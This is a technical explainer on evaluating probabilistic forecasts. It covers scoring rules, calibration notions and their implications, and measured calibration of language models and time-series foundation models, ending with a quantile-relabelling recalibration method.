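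The even spread of users is an assumption, and other scoring rules weight users differently. Gneiting and Raftery note that the logarithmic score for yes/no events gives much more weight to users with ratios near 0 or 1, who care whether a rare event has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software package, explains that every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of this kind, so choosing a rule means choosing how much weight each user gets.

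### The case for checking only one quantile

The shop could object that it needs only the 90% quantile, because any two forecasters who agree on that number lead to the same order and the same profit. The objection has some support in *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025), which matches types of forecast to typical tasks and concludes that simpler types are enough for many of them.

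We can test the objection with a forecaster who is right only at the 90% quantile. This forecaster uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, as before, but scaled so that its 90% quantile matches Correct's. The shop then orders 10,256 items, which is the right number, so the objection is correct about the order.

The t forecast overstates the shop's expected loss from surpluses and shortages, putting it at $456 a month when the true figure is $351. If a faster supplier offered to remove the need to order in advance for $400 a month, the shop would accept and pay more than it saved. The cost of a decision depends on how far outcomes fall beyond the quantile, as well as on the quantile itself.

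The objection also depends on the costs staying the same. If running short became 99 times as costly as a surplus, the shop would need the 99% quantile, and using the t forecast would cost it 33% more than using Correct.

A forecast's publisher usually has many users and doesn't know their costs. For this reason, *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's weather model, reports the economic value of its forecasts for a range of cost-loss ratios. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes a similar plot, the Murphy diagram, which shows the average score at each possible decision threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, every user should prefer that forecaster. If the curves cross, as Narrow's and Wide's would, the better forecaster depends on the user.

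Some users need more than a full set of quantiles. To estimate the chance of losing more than 5% over a week, a risk manager has to know whether bad days tend to follow each other. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that separate distributions for each day do not contain this information.

A user who cares about only one region can score that region alone with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives some thresholds more weight than others or leaves some out. But this score may barely penalize a forecast that badly underestimates the chance of large losses. If we count only thresholds below −4%, Wide's score is about two and a half times Correct's, while Narrow's is only 1% higher than Correct's. Yet Narrow gives a loss of more than 4% a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and such losses happen about once every 44 days. The penalty is small because the squared gap between two small probabilities is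 tiny, even if one is hundreds of times the other. For a user worried about large losses, the pinball loss at the 1% level is a better measure, since Narrow's is 171% higher than Correct's.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A poor score can mean that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong or that the forecaster knows little. It can also mean that the outcome was hard to predict. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these for the Brier score:

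average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate the three parts, Arnold, Walz and colleagues group the forecasts by stated probability and replace each one with the frequency of the event in its group, which gives a calibrated version of the forecaster. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Discrimination is how much better the calibrated version scores than the base-rate forecaster does.

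Suppose it rains on 300 of 1,000 days. The four forecasters below all state an average probability of 30%, which matches the event rate.

- Base Rate says 30% every day.
- Informed says 60% on 400 days, when it rains 60% of the time, and 10% on the other 600, when it rains 10% of the time.
- Exaggerator picks out the same 400 days but says 75% on those and 0% on the rest.
- Guesser also says 75% on 400 days and 0% on the rest, but chooses the days at random.

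| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Rate | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Exaggerator | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.165 |
| Guesser | 0.135 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.345 |

Base Rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast on a day when the chance of rain is 60% as on a day when it is 10%, so its discrimination is zero. Informed is just as well calibrated and scores much better. Even Exaggerator, which is miscalibrated, beats Base Rate, because knowing which days are likely to be wet helps its score more than exaggerating hurts it.

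The CRPS can be split the same way. Correct, Narrow and Wide each repeat one forecast every day, so their discrimination is zero. The uncertainty is 1.13, which is Correct's score. Miscalibration adds 0.09 to Narrow's score and 0.18 to Wide's.

When forecasts change from day to day, all three parts contribute to the score. In the market with equal numbers of calm days, with a standard deviation of 1%, and turbulent days, with 3%, uncertainty is 1.195. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming scores 1.128, an improvement of 0.067. The forecaster who always swaps the two standard deviations scores 1.395, despite matching every event rate. These forecasts still separate calm days from turbulent ones perfectly, so discrimination is again 0.067, but miscalibration is 0.266, four times as large.

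Gneiting and Raftery showed a similar contrast for prediction intervals in a simulation. They generated 100,000 values of a series whose volatility depends on its previous value, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals. All three contained about 95% of the outcomes. They scored the intervals with a rule that penalizes width and the distance of any miss. Intervals from the true distribution for each day had an average penalty of 0.48. Using the same interval every day, the equivalent of stating the base rate, gave 0.79. A third method produced the narrowest intervals on average, but its penalty was 0.52 because its intervals shrank to a single point when volatility was highest.

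No two real distribution forecasts are exactly alike, so the grouping step puts one forecast and one outcome in each group. The "calibrated version" of each forecast is then a perfect prediction of its outcome, and the method counts the whole score as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution is higher. They can then use similar forecasts to estimate the calibrated version, and their approach also guarantees that none of the three parts is negative.

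## Why calibration at every quantile is still not enough

Coverage could not separate the good intervals from the poor ones in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation because it is an average over all forecasts. If 20% of outcomes fall below a forecaster's 10% quantile on half of the days, and none do on the other half, the coverage is the correct 10%, though the quantile is wrong every day. Errors can cancel like this at every quantile level at once, which puts the whole coverage plot on the diagonal.

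### Four forecasters on the diagonal

Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation to show why calibration at every quantile is not enough. On each of 10,000 days, the computer draws a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, written N(μ, 1). Four forecasters predict the outcome.

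- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution, N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and states N(0, 2) every day, which is the distribution of outcomes over the whole record.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but states an equal mixture of two normal distributions. One is the true distribution, and the other is the same curve shifted up or down by 1, depending on a daily coin toss.
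- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gives the job to one of three students at random each day. One student's mean is too high by 0.5, and another's is too low by 0.5. The third has the right mean but states a variance of 1.69.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
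| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

All four PIT histograms are practically flat. The first three forecasters are calibrated at every quantile by construction, so only chance moves their coverage away from 50% and 90%. Hamill's forecaster is very slightly miscalibrated, but its long-run coverage is always within 0.32 percentage points of the stated level. Time series analysts often also check whether the PIT values are independent from day to day, but that would not distinguish these forecasters either, because the simulation draws each day separately.

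Averaging over all the days hides errors that show up when the days are grouped by the kind of error. For each group, the table gives the long-run share of outcomes below the forecast 10% quantile.

| Forecaster | Kind of day | Outcomes below the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Every day | 10% |
| Climatological | μ = −1 | 21% |
| Climatological | μ = +1 | 0.2% |
| Unfocused | Extra curve above the true one | 17.4% |
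| Unfocused | Extra curve below the true one | 2.6% |
| Hamill's | Mean too high | 21.7% |
| Hamill's | Mean too low | 3.7% |
| Hamill's | Variance too large | 4.8% |

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly at every quantile level. On a day with μ = 0 and the extra curve centred on 1, the forecast p-quantile q satisfies ½Φ(q) + ½Φ(q − 1) = p. The true share of outcomes below q is Φ(q), which is more than p. When μ is still 0 but the extra curve is centred on −1, the whole forecast sits one unit lower, so its p-quantile is q − 1 and the true share below it is Φ(q − 1), which is less than p. The two kinds of day are equally common, so the overall coverage is the average of Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1), which is p.

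The CRPS and the logarithmic score do distinguish the four forecasters. The ideal forecaster scores best on both, as any proper scoring rule guarantees in the long run, and would be the best choice for every user, whatever their costs. The climatological forecaster scores worst on both. The other two forecasters are wrong in some way every day, but they score better than the climatological forecaster because they use μ.

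### Sharpness, and how far to trust it

Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing between forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so it can't show on its own whether a forecast is good. Narrow is sharper than Correct, and a forecaster who names a single value with certainty is sharper still. But among calibrated forecasters, the one with narrower intervals has usually made better use of the available information. In the simulation, ranking the calibrated forecasters by the width of their 90% intervals gives the same order as ranking them by CRPS.

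The principle also works on real data. The same paper compares three ways of forecasting average hourly wind speed two hours ahead at Stateline, a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The persistence method builds its forecast from the latest wind speed and its own 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method is a standard time-series model. The regime-switching method also uses readings from two nearby weather towers and fits a separate model to each wind pattern. The test covered 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003.

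| Method | PIT histogram | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Flat | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | Hump-shaped | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | Flat | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

Persistence has the worst score of the three methods, even though its histogram is flatter than the autoregressive model's. The 90% intervals from persistence are 41% wider than those from the regime-switching method, whose histogram is just as flat.

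Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster can't be sharper than the ideal one, but they showed that a forecaster calibrated at every quantile can be. For an example based on their construction, suppose half of all days are turbulent and half are calm, and a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 4% on turbulent days and 1% on calm days. The forecaster always states an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 4% and 2% on turbulent days and 2% and 1% on calm days.

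This forecaster is calibrated at every quantile. Returns fall below the forecast 10% quantile on 17.1% of turbulent days and 2.9% of calm days, which averages to 10%, and the errors at other levels cancel in the same way. The forecast variance averages 6.25, while the true variance averages 8.5, so maximising sharpness subject to calibration would favour this forecaster over an ideal one who knows the true distribution. The CRPS, for which lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 1.44 for this forecaster and 1.41 for the ideal one. It is safer to rank forecasters by a proper score and use sharpness to explain the ranking.

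A forecaster who always issues the same distribution does not have this weakness. Gneiting and colleagues proved that if such a forecaster is calibrated at every quantile, the forecast variance is at least as large as the average true variance. In their simulation, this climatological forecaster's variance is 2 and the true variance is 1.

Average width can also mislead when volatility changes a lot, because it doesn't show how much the widths of the intervals vary. At Stateline, the persistence intervals varied the most in width.

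### Does calibration at every quantile guarantee the right event rates?

Correct, Narrow and Wide all match the frequency of price rises, but that does not make their quantiles right. If a forecaster is right at every quantile, will the event rates match too?

If a forecaster always issues the same distribution, calibration at every quantile also guarantees correct event rates, because each threshold is the same quantile every day. When forecasts vary, a return of −1% may be the 30% quantile today and the 5% quantile tomorrow, so that guarantee no longer holds.

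Gneiting and colleagues therefore define a separate property, marginal calibration, which requires that for every threshold x,

average of Fₜ(x) over all forecasts = share of outcomes at or below x.

The unfocused forecaster is calibrated at every quantile but gets some event rates wrong. Averaged over many days, its forecasts form a mixture of three normal distributions, half of it N(0, 2) and a quarter each of N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2). The outcomes follow N(0, 2), which is less spread out. The two agree at a threshold of 0 by symmetry, but the average forecast chance of an outcome above 2 is 10.3%, and only 7.9% of outcomes are that high. Over 10,000 days, that is about 1,035 forecast and 786 observed. If the forecasts and outcomes were all shifted down by 2, the same gap would apply to how often outcomes are above zero, which corresponds to how often a price rises.

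The forecaster who swaps the spreads of calm and turbulent days has the opposite fault, getting the event rates right but the quantiles wrong. Gneiting and colleagues give the example of a sign-biased forecaster, who knows μ but forecasts N(−μ, 1). The average forecast is still N(0, 2), but 28% of outcomes fall below the forecast 10% quantile. Neither property implies the other, so a forecaster should be checked for both.

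Marginal calibration without calibration at the quantiles is also common. Many forecasting systems, including weather ensembles and generative neural networks, produce random samples instead of a formula for F. Resin and colleagues consider the best case, in which the samples and the outcome all come from the same true distribution. Suppose there are ten samples. The share of samples below any fixed threshold is right on average, so the forecast is marginally calibrated. But the outcome is equally likely to take any of the eleven possible ranks among the samples, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/11, or 18%, even though the forecast probability of this is zero. The 90% quantile is the ninth-smallest sample, and only 82% of outcomes fall at or below it.

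A marginal calibration plot shows the average forecast distribution minus the distribution of the outcomes, at every threshold. At Stateline, this plot showed a fault that did not appear in the flat histograms. The forecasts put some probability on a wind speed of exactly zero, but hourly speeds below 1 metre per second almost never occurred. A modified regime-switching method that no longer concentrated probability at zero performed slightly but consistently better.

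### The direction of the next change

A price rise means that tomorrow's price is above today's, so the threshold changes every day. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) study this kind of event in *Parity Calibration*. Their motivating example is a hospital in a pandemic that wants to know whether admissions will be higher or lower than they are now. If Fₜ is the forecast for the next value and yₜ₋₁ is the latest one, the forecast chance of a decrease is Fₜ(yₜ₋₁). Forecasts are parity calibrated if decreases happen 70% of the time when this chance is 70%, and likewise for every other probability.

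A forecast can be calibrated at every quantile and still be wrong every day. In an artificial example from Chung and colleagues, the outcome comes from the negative half of a standard normal distribution on odd days and from the positive half on even days, but the forecaster states the full standard normal distribution every day. On odd days 20% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% quantile and on even days none do, so the overall coverage is 10%, as it should be. The errors on odd and even days cancel in the same way at every other quantile.

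The value decreases on every odd day and increases on every even day. The forecaster's stated chance of a decrease is between 50% and 100% on odd days and below 50% on even days. Averaged over all days, it is 50%, which matches the event rate. But on the days when the forecaster says 60%, the value always decreases. The forecaster always favors the correct outcome, but the probability it gives that outcome is on average 25 points too low.

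Real forecasts can fail more harmfully. Chung and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to forecast air pressure in Jena, Germany, as a normal distribution, using measurements taken every ten minutes between 2009 and 2016. The coverage of its quantiles differed from the stated level by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, but its implied probabilities of a decrease were wrong by an average of 34.9 points. The direction to which it gave the higher probability was right only 40% of the time, so betting on the opposite direction would have been profitable.

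A likely reason is that the forecasts lag behind slow changes in pressure. During a long rise, the forecast distribution sits below the latest value, implying a probable fall, but the pressure keeps rising. During a long fall, the same lag causes the opposite error. These errors cancel in the coverage plot because it ignores the order of the observations.

A second model shows that a parity-miscalibrated forecast can still be useful. It predicted a signal of how efficiently a fusion reactor in San Diego was running. Its coverage was off by only 1.1 points on average and its probabilities of a decrease by 26 points, but it got the direction right 77% of the time. Its forecasts contained a lot of information about the direction, even though the probabilities were poorly calibrated, whereas the air-pressure model had the direction backwards. Calibration errors alone would not distinguish the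 two models.

The usual remedy is to forecast the direction separately. When Chung and colleagues trained a network directly on whether the pressure decreased, the error fell from 0.349 to 0.026 and the accuracy rose to 61%. This is reasonable for a user who only needs the direction, but the second model does not predict how far the pressure will move.

Correcting the direction probabilities does not always reduce the loss from decisions either. Chung and colleagues imagined a policymaker who chooses tight, mild or no restrictions each week, based on the chance that COVID-19 cases will fall in each US state. With probabilities taken directly from published forecasts, the policymaker's total loss was 2,119. One correction method reduced the parity error from 0.060 to 0.041 but increased the loss to 2,196, because the corrected probabilities were worse at separating rises from falls. Another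 method reduced the error to 0.033 and the loss to 2,050, and its probabilities were slightly better at separating rises from falls than the uncorrected ones.

### Stronger notions, and what implies what

Most of these failures can be fixed in the same way, by requiring the right frequencies within groups of forecasts instead of over all forecasts at once. Different groupings give different notions of calibration.

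| Notion | What must match | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among forecasts that state the same whole distribution, outcomes follow that distribution | Many repeats of identical forecasts |
| Threshold calibration | For every threshold, among forecasts that state the same chance of an outcome at or below it, that share of outcomes falls there | One reliability diagram per threshold |
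| Conditional quantile calibration | For every level p, among forecasts that state the same p-quantile, a share p of outcomes falls below it | One reliability diagram per level |
| Calibration at every quantile | For every level p, a share p of all outcomes falls below the p-quantile | One coverage plot |
| Marginal calibration | For every threshold, the average stated probability equals the event rate | One plot of two averages |

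Gneiting and Resin showed that auto-calibration implies all the other kinds of calibration. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, because forecasts that are right in every group are also right on average, and conditional quantile calibration implies calibration at every quantile for the same reason. If all the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range, threshold calibration and conditional quantile calibration are equivalent, so either one implies both marginal calibration and calibration at every quantile. (The proof assumes that the forecaster chooses from a list of distributions that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on; Gneiting and Resin conjecture that this restriction is unnecessary.) For yes/no events the distinctions largely disappear, and reliability is the same as auto-calibration.

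None of the implications holds in reverse. A forecaster can be right at every quantile and every event rate and still be badly wrong, as an example from Gneiting and Resin shows. Rescaled to daily returns, the example has three bands, −3% to −1%, −1% to +1%, and +1% to +3%, with returns spread evenly within each. There are three equally common kinds of day.

| Kind of day | Stated chance of each band | True chance of each band | Stated chance of a rise | True chance of a rise |
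|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 37.5% | 45% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 62.5% | 55% |

Each band has an average stated chance of one third and contains one third of the returns, so the event rates match. The quantiles are right as well. For example, the forecast 25% quantile is −2% on A days and −1% on B and C days, and the shares of returns below it on A, B and C days are 25%, 10% and 40%, which average 25%. But the forecaster gives the price a 37.5% chance of rising on days when the true chance is 45%. A reliability diagram for price rises would reveal this error, but a coverage plot or a marginal calibration plot would not.

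Resin and colleagues give an example that passes every test in the table except auto-calibration. It has six possible forecasts for an outcome that can be 1, 2 or 3. One forecast gives the three values chances of 60%, 20% and 20%, when the true chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. It therefore gives an 80% chance of a 1 or a 2, when the true chance is 90%. Two other forecasts also give 80%, when the true chances are 80% and 70%, so the true chances for the three forecasts average 80%.

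Auto-calibration is the strongest notion that depends only on the forecasts and their outcomes, but satisfying it does not make a forecaster good. The climatological forecaster satisfies it, since the outcomes over the whole record follow N(0, 2). So does the forecaster in the odd-and-even example, who fails parity calibration because the forecast ignores information in the previous day's outcome. Some stronger notions also group the forecasts by outside information, such as the season or a patient's age. But a forecaster who ignores useful information can always fail a test based on that information.

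Grouping days by the forecast's stated spread can make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. The ideal forecaster in the simulation states a standard deviation of 1 every day, but the outcomes over all those days have a standard deviation of 1.41 because the mean also varies from day to day. The right check within such a group is how often outcomes fall below each day's own quantiles.

"Quantile calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Chung and colleagues use it for calibration at every quantile, averaged over all forecasts, which other papers call probabilistic calibration, average calibration or simply calibration. Gneiting and Resin use it for the much stricter conditional version. Resin and colleagues call the first "unconditional quantile calibration" and the second "quantile calibration", and they slightly relax the 2023 definition of the second for forecasts that have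 more than one possible median or other quantile. A claim that a model is "quantile calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the forecasts were grouped first.

### Which notions can be checked

Auto-calibration, the strongest notion, is the hardest to check. Resin and colleagues call checking it for a numerical forecast "very difficult, if not impossible". It would take many occasions on which the forecaster issued exactly the same distribution, and real forecasts almost never repeat. The two conditional notions in the middle of the table are testable, but each diagram covers only one threshold or one level, so a full check needs a great many diagrams.

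Gneiting and Resin recommend starting with the two easy checks at the bottom of the table. A forecast that clearly fails either one also fails stricter notions of calibration, so there is little point in continuing. If it passes both, the next step is to draw reliability diagrams for the thresholds and levels that matter to the user.

Even these diagrams need some way of grouping similar forecasts. The method in Gneiting and Resin avoids choosing the groups by hand:

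1. Sort the forecasts by their stated 75% quantile, and put each one in its own group.
2. For each group, calculate the 75% quantile of its outcomes.
3. If a group's result is higher than that of the next group up, merge the two and recalculate.
4. Repeat until the results never decrease, then plot them against the stated quantiles.

Like the method that splits the CRPS into its three parts, the procedure assumes that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Where they don't, the diagram has a flat stretch, which is a sign of miscalibration.

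Gneiting and Resin applied these steps to the Bank of England's forecasts of consumer price inflation, which the Bank has issued every quarter since 2004 for up to six quarters ahead. They drew reliability diagrams for the chance that inflation would be at or below the 2% target and for the 75% quantile. The forecasts for one quarter ahead deviated only slightly from calibration. Those for four or more quarters ahead deviated much more, and scored worse than forecasting the same value every quarter. That constant value was calculated from the whole record, so nobody could have known it in advance, and the record is short because there are only four forecasts a year. The comparison still suggests that the Bank's forecasts had little value beyond three quarters.

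### Low prices on an Indian power exchange

Electricity price forecasts are a recent example of how good average coverage may hide errors. In *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pratap (2026) forecast the next day's prices on an Indian market for renewable power. The market sets a price for every 15 minutes, so the 257-day test period, from January to mid-September 2026, contained 24,672 prices. The main model's 80% intervals contained 81.2% of these prices, but only 64.0% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour.

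A second model, with more input data, had 83.2% coverage, but its intervals were 2.56 times as wide on average and its pinball loss was 12% higher. Intervals that wide would be of little use to a buyer planning around them.

The 64% figure is weaker evidence of a conditional failure than it seems, because Pratap selected the low prices after the fact. Any forecaster does worse on days chosen for their extreme outcomes. In the four-forecaster simulation, about 8% of outcomes are below −2, and the ideal forecaster's 80% interval contains only about 49% of those, even though no forecaster could do better. Pratap treats these groups as diagnostics, since nobody can know in advance which prices will be low. A fair check would group the prices by something known when the forecast is issued, such as all the 15-minute periods for which the model's median forecast was below 1,000 rupees. An ideal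 forecaster's 80% intervals would contain 80% of the prices in that group.

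## How well current models are calibrated, and what recalibration repairs

Language models can give prediction intervals for unknown quantities, as Duke asks finance executives to do. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. They generated the questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and used only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main version of the test, models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering.

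All 11 models fell short of 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of the answers inside its intervals, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last, with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so chance does not explain the shortfall. If the errors were normal and only the widths were wrong, Gemini's intervals would be about three-quarters as wide as they should be and DeepSeek's about half. DeepSeek would then be roughly as overconfident as Narrow.

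Asking for a specific probability improves coverage. When the prompt did not mention one, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. People often see model-made ranges without a stated probability. For example, GPT-5.1 volunteered a "plausible range" for Montreal's population in 2027 when asked only for a forecast. Three models widened their intervals as the requested probability rose from 80% to 90% and then 95%, but by too little, and the shortfall grew at each step. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

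Coverage also got worse as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Some of this drop may come from sorting the questions by their answers, as with the low prices on the Indian power exchange, but that effect is probably small here because the rough size of a population or a budget is usually known in advance.

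Some of the questions were not really forecasts. One example in the paper asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they had settled at $300 billion in November 2024. Such questions are easy for a model that has the news in its training data, so coverage on open questions may be lower than the headline figures. But newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and the companies have since released newer generations, so 79.1% may understate what the best models can do now.

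### Questions with a fixed answer

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models' estimates of fixed quantities. Its benchmark, FermiEval, takes its questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model gives its answer as an exponent of ten, here 13, so an interval from 12 to 14 means between one trillion and one hundred trillion pennies.

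On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right answer 65% of the time. Coverage barely changed with the stated probability. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. The main tests used small, inexpensive models that are now well out of date, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the 65% figure is a better guide to those models than to current ones.

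Epstein and colleagues suggest that a language model's stated interval is based on only a random slice of its distribution, as if the slice were the whole. If the slice contains a share β of the probability, and the full distribution is calibrated, an interval with stated probability c has coverage β × c. With β = 0.65, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results. But the match does not establish the mechanism, because a model that wrote nearly the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt asked for would also have flat coverage.

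There is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities are more cautious than its stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each possible first token of its answer. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The new intervals scored better than the stated ones at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at the 90% level, where the penalty for extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

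### An early test on stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found much better coverage with GPT-4o. They gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock and asked it to answer the three questions from Duke's survey for the following month. They did this for 10,000 cases, using 100 stocks in each of 100 random months between 1926 and 2023. Leaving the stocks unnamed made it harder for the model to recall what had happened next.

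The model's 80% intervals contained 76.9% of the actual returns, slightly worse than the 79.0% that the 10% and 90% quantiles of each stock's past returns would have given. Its average expected return was too high, at 2.2% a month, when the actual average was 1.15% and the past returns in the prompt averaged 1.4%. Yet both ends of its intervals tended to be below the corresponding historical quantiles, and the 90% quantile was, if anything, too low.

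Chen and colleagues conclude that language models are better than humans at gauging risk, since the executives' intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. This comparison favors GPT-4o, because its prompt included the relevant past returns, while the executives had to forecast a year of the whole market's returns without a list of past returns in the question.

### Time-series foundation models

Calibration should be easier for models that specialise in time series, since many of them learn quantiles directly by minimising the pinball loss. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 such models, without further training on the tasks, on 55 short-term forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval, the benchmark also used for Morpheus-2.0.

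The researchers measured calibration error as the average gap between observed coverage and the stated level, over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. They calculated it in three ways:

- Pooled error compares coverage with the level after averaging over all forecasts, however far ahead they look.
- Per-horizon error does the comparison separately for each step ahead, and then averages the gaps.
- Conditional error also compares coverage within groups of forecasts that state similar values for the quantile.

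For scale, Narrow would have a pooled error of 9.9 points, and a normal forecast whose standard deviation is about a quarter too small would have an error of 5 points. The table gives results for seven of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Pooled error | Per-horizon error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
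| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial, which produces random samples of the future instead of quantiles, had the largest error. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. A normal forecast would have the same coverage if its standard deviation were about 41% of the true one.

The errors increase from left to right for every model, as they must. Suppose a model's 10% quantile covers 5% of outcomes one day ahead and 15% two days ahead. The pooled coverage is 10%, so the pooled error is zero, but the error at each horizon is 5 points. Grouping by the stated quantile reveals more errors that cancel in the average. Across all models and tasks, the per-horizon error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error.

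Part of this increase is noise. If a task had only 50 independent forecasts at each horizon, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a per-horizon error of about 4.8 points. Between a quarter and just over half of the further rise to the conditional error remained after the researchers subtracted their estimate of the part due to chance. For tasks with at least 50 forecast dates, the difference between pooled and per-horizon error was statistically significant for 86% of model-task pairs, and the difference between per-horizon and conditional error was significant for 69%.

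Two of the pairs illustrate conditional errors. When Moirai-Small predicted a peak in air pollution, 27% of the actual values fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of the actual speeds were above its 90% quantile. In both cases, the actual values were less extreme than the forecast. The errors had the opposite sign when the models predicted clean air or fast traffic, so both pairs looked well calibrated on average.

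### Why an earlier study was more favourable

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond Accuracy* that time-series foundation models tend to be well calibrated and are not systematically overconfident. They tested five models on six datasets covering online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The calibration error was about 5 points or less on every dataset except patents. Two older kinds of model, ARIMA and N-BEATS, did worse and usually gave intervals that were too wide.

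The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adler and colleagues measured pooled error, and the later study also found a pooled error of about 5 points for Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, which both studies tested. Its conclusion is less favourable mainly because it also reports the two stricter errors. The choice of models matters too, because all five of Adler and colleagues' models output quantiles directly, while Sundial and Chronos-T5, which had the largest errors in the later study, do not. The later study also covered many more datasets than Adler and colleagues' six, which may not be representative.

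The standard for "well calibrated" also varies. Adler and colleagues judged an error of 5 points against a maximum of 50 and against the errors of older models. Both are easy standards. A model reaches the 50-point maximum only if every outcome falls on the same side of all nine quantiles.

Adler and colleagues found overconfidence in long forecasts. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so they extend a forecast by treating their earlier predictions as data. In one version of this method, which forecast 16 or 32 steps at a time, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Models that could forecast the whole period at once tended to be better calibrated and were not significantly overconfident.

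Results for other models vary widely. *TinyCast* (2026), a paper on a compact model, reports that the model's 80% intervals contained 68.0% of outcomes on GIFT-Eval. Morpheus-2.0's contained 49.3% and t0-alpha's 78.4%, though the three papers did not all weight the tasks in the same way. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) found that the coverage of the foundation models it tested was within 2 percentage points of the stated level at the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Users therefore need to check the calibration of the particular model they use, preferably on data like their own.

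### Relabelling the quantiles

If a model is overconfident in a consistent way, its past coverage shows how to correct it. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, turned this into a general method that leaves the model unchanged. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles.

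1. Collect forecasts and outcomes that the model did not learn from.
2. Calculate the PIT value of each outcome.
3. Draw the coverage curve from the PIT values, and call its height at level p R(p).
4. Smooth R if necessary, making sure that it never decreases.
5. In each new forecast, replace every F(y) with R(F(y)).

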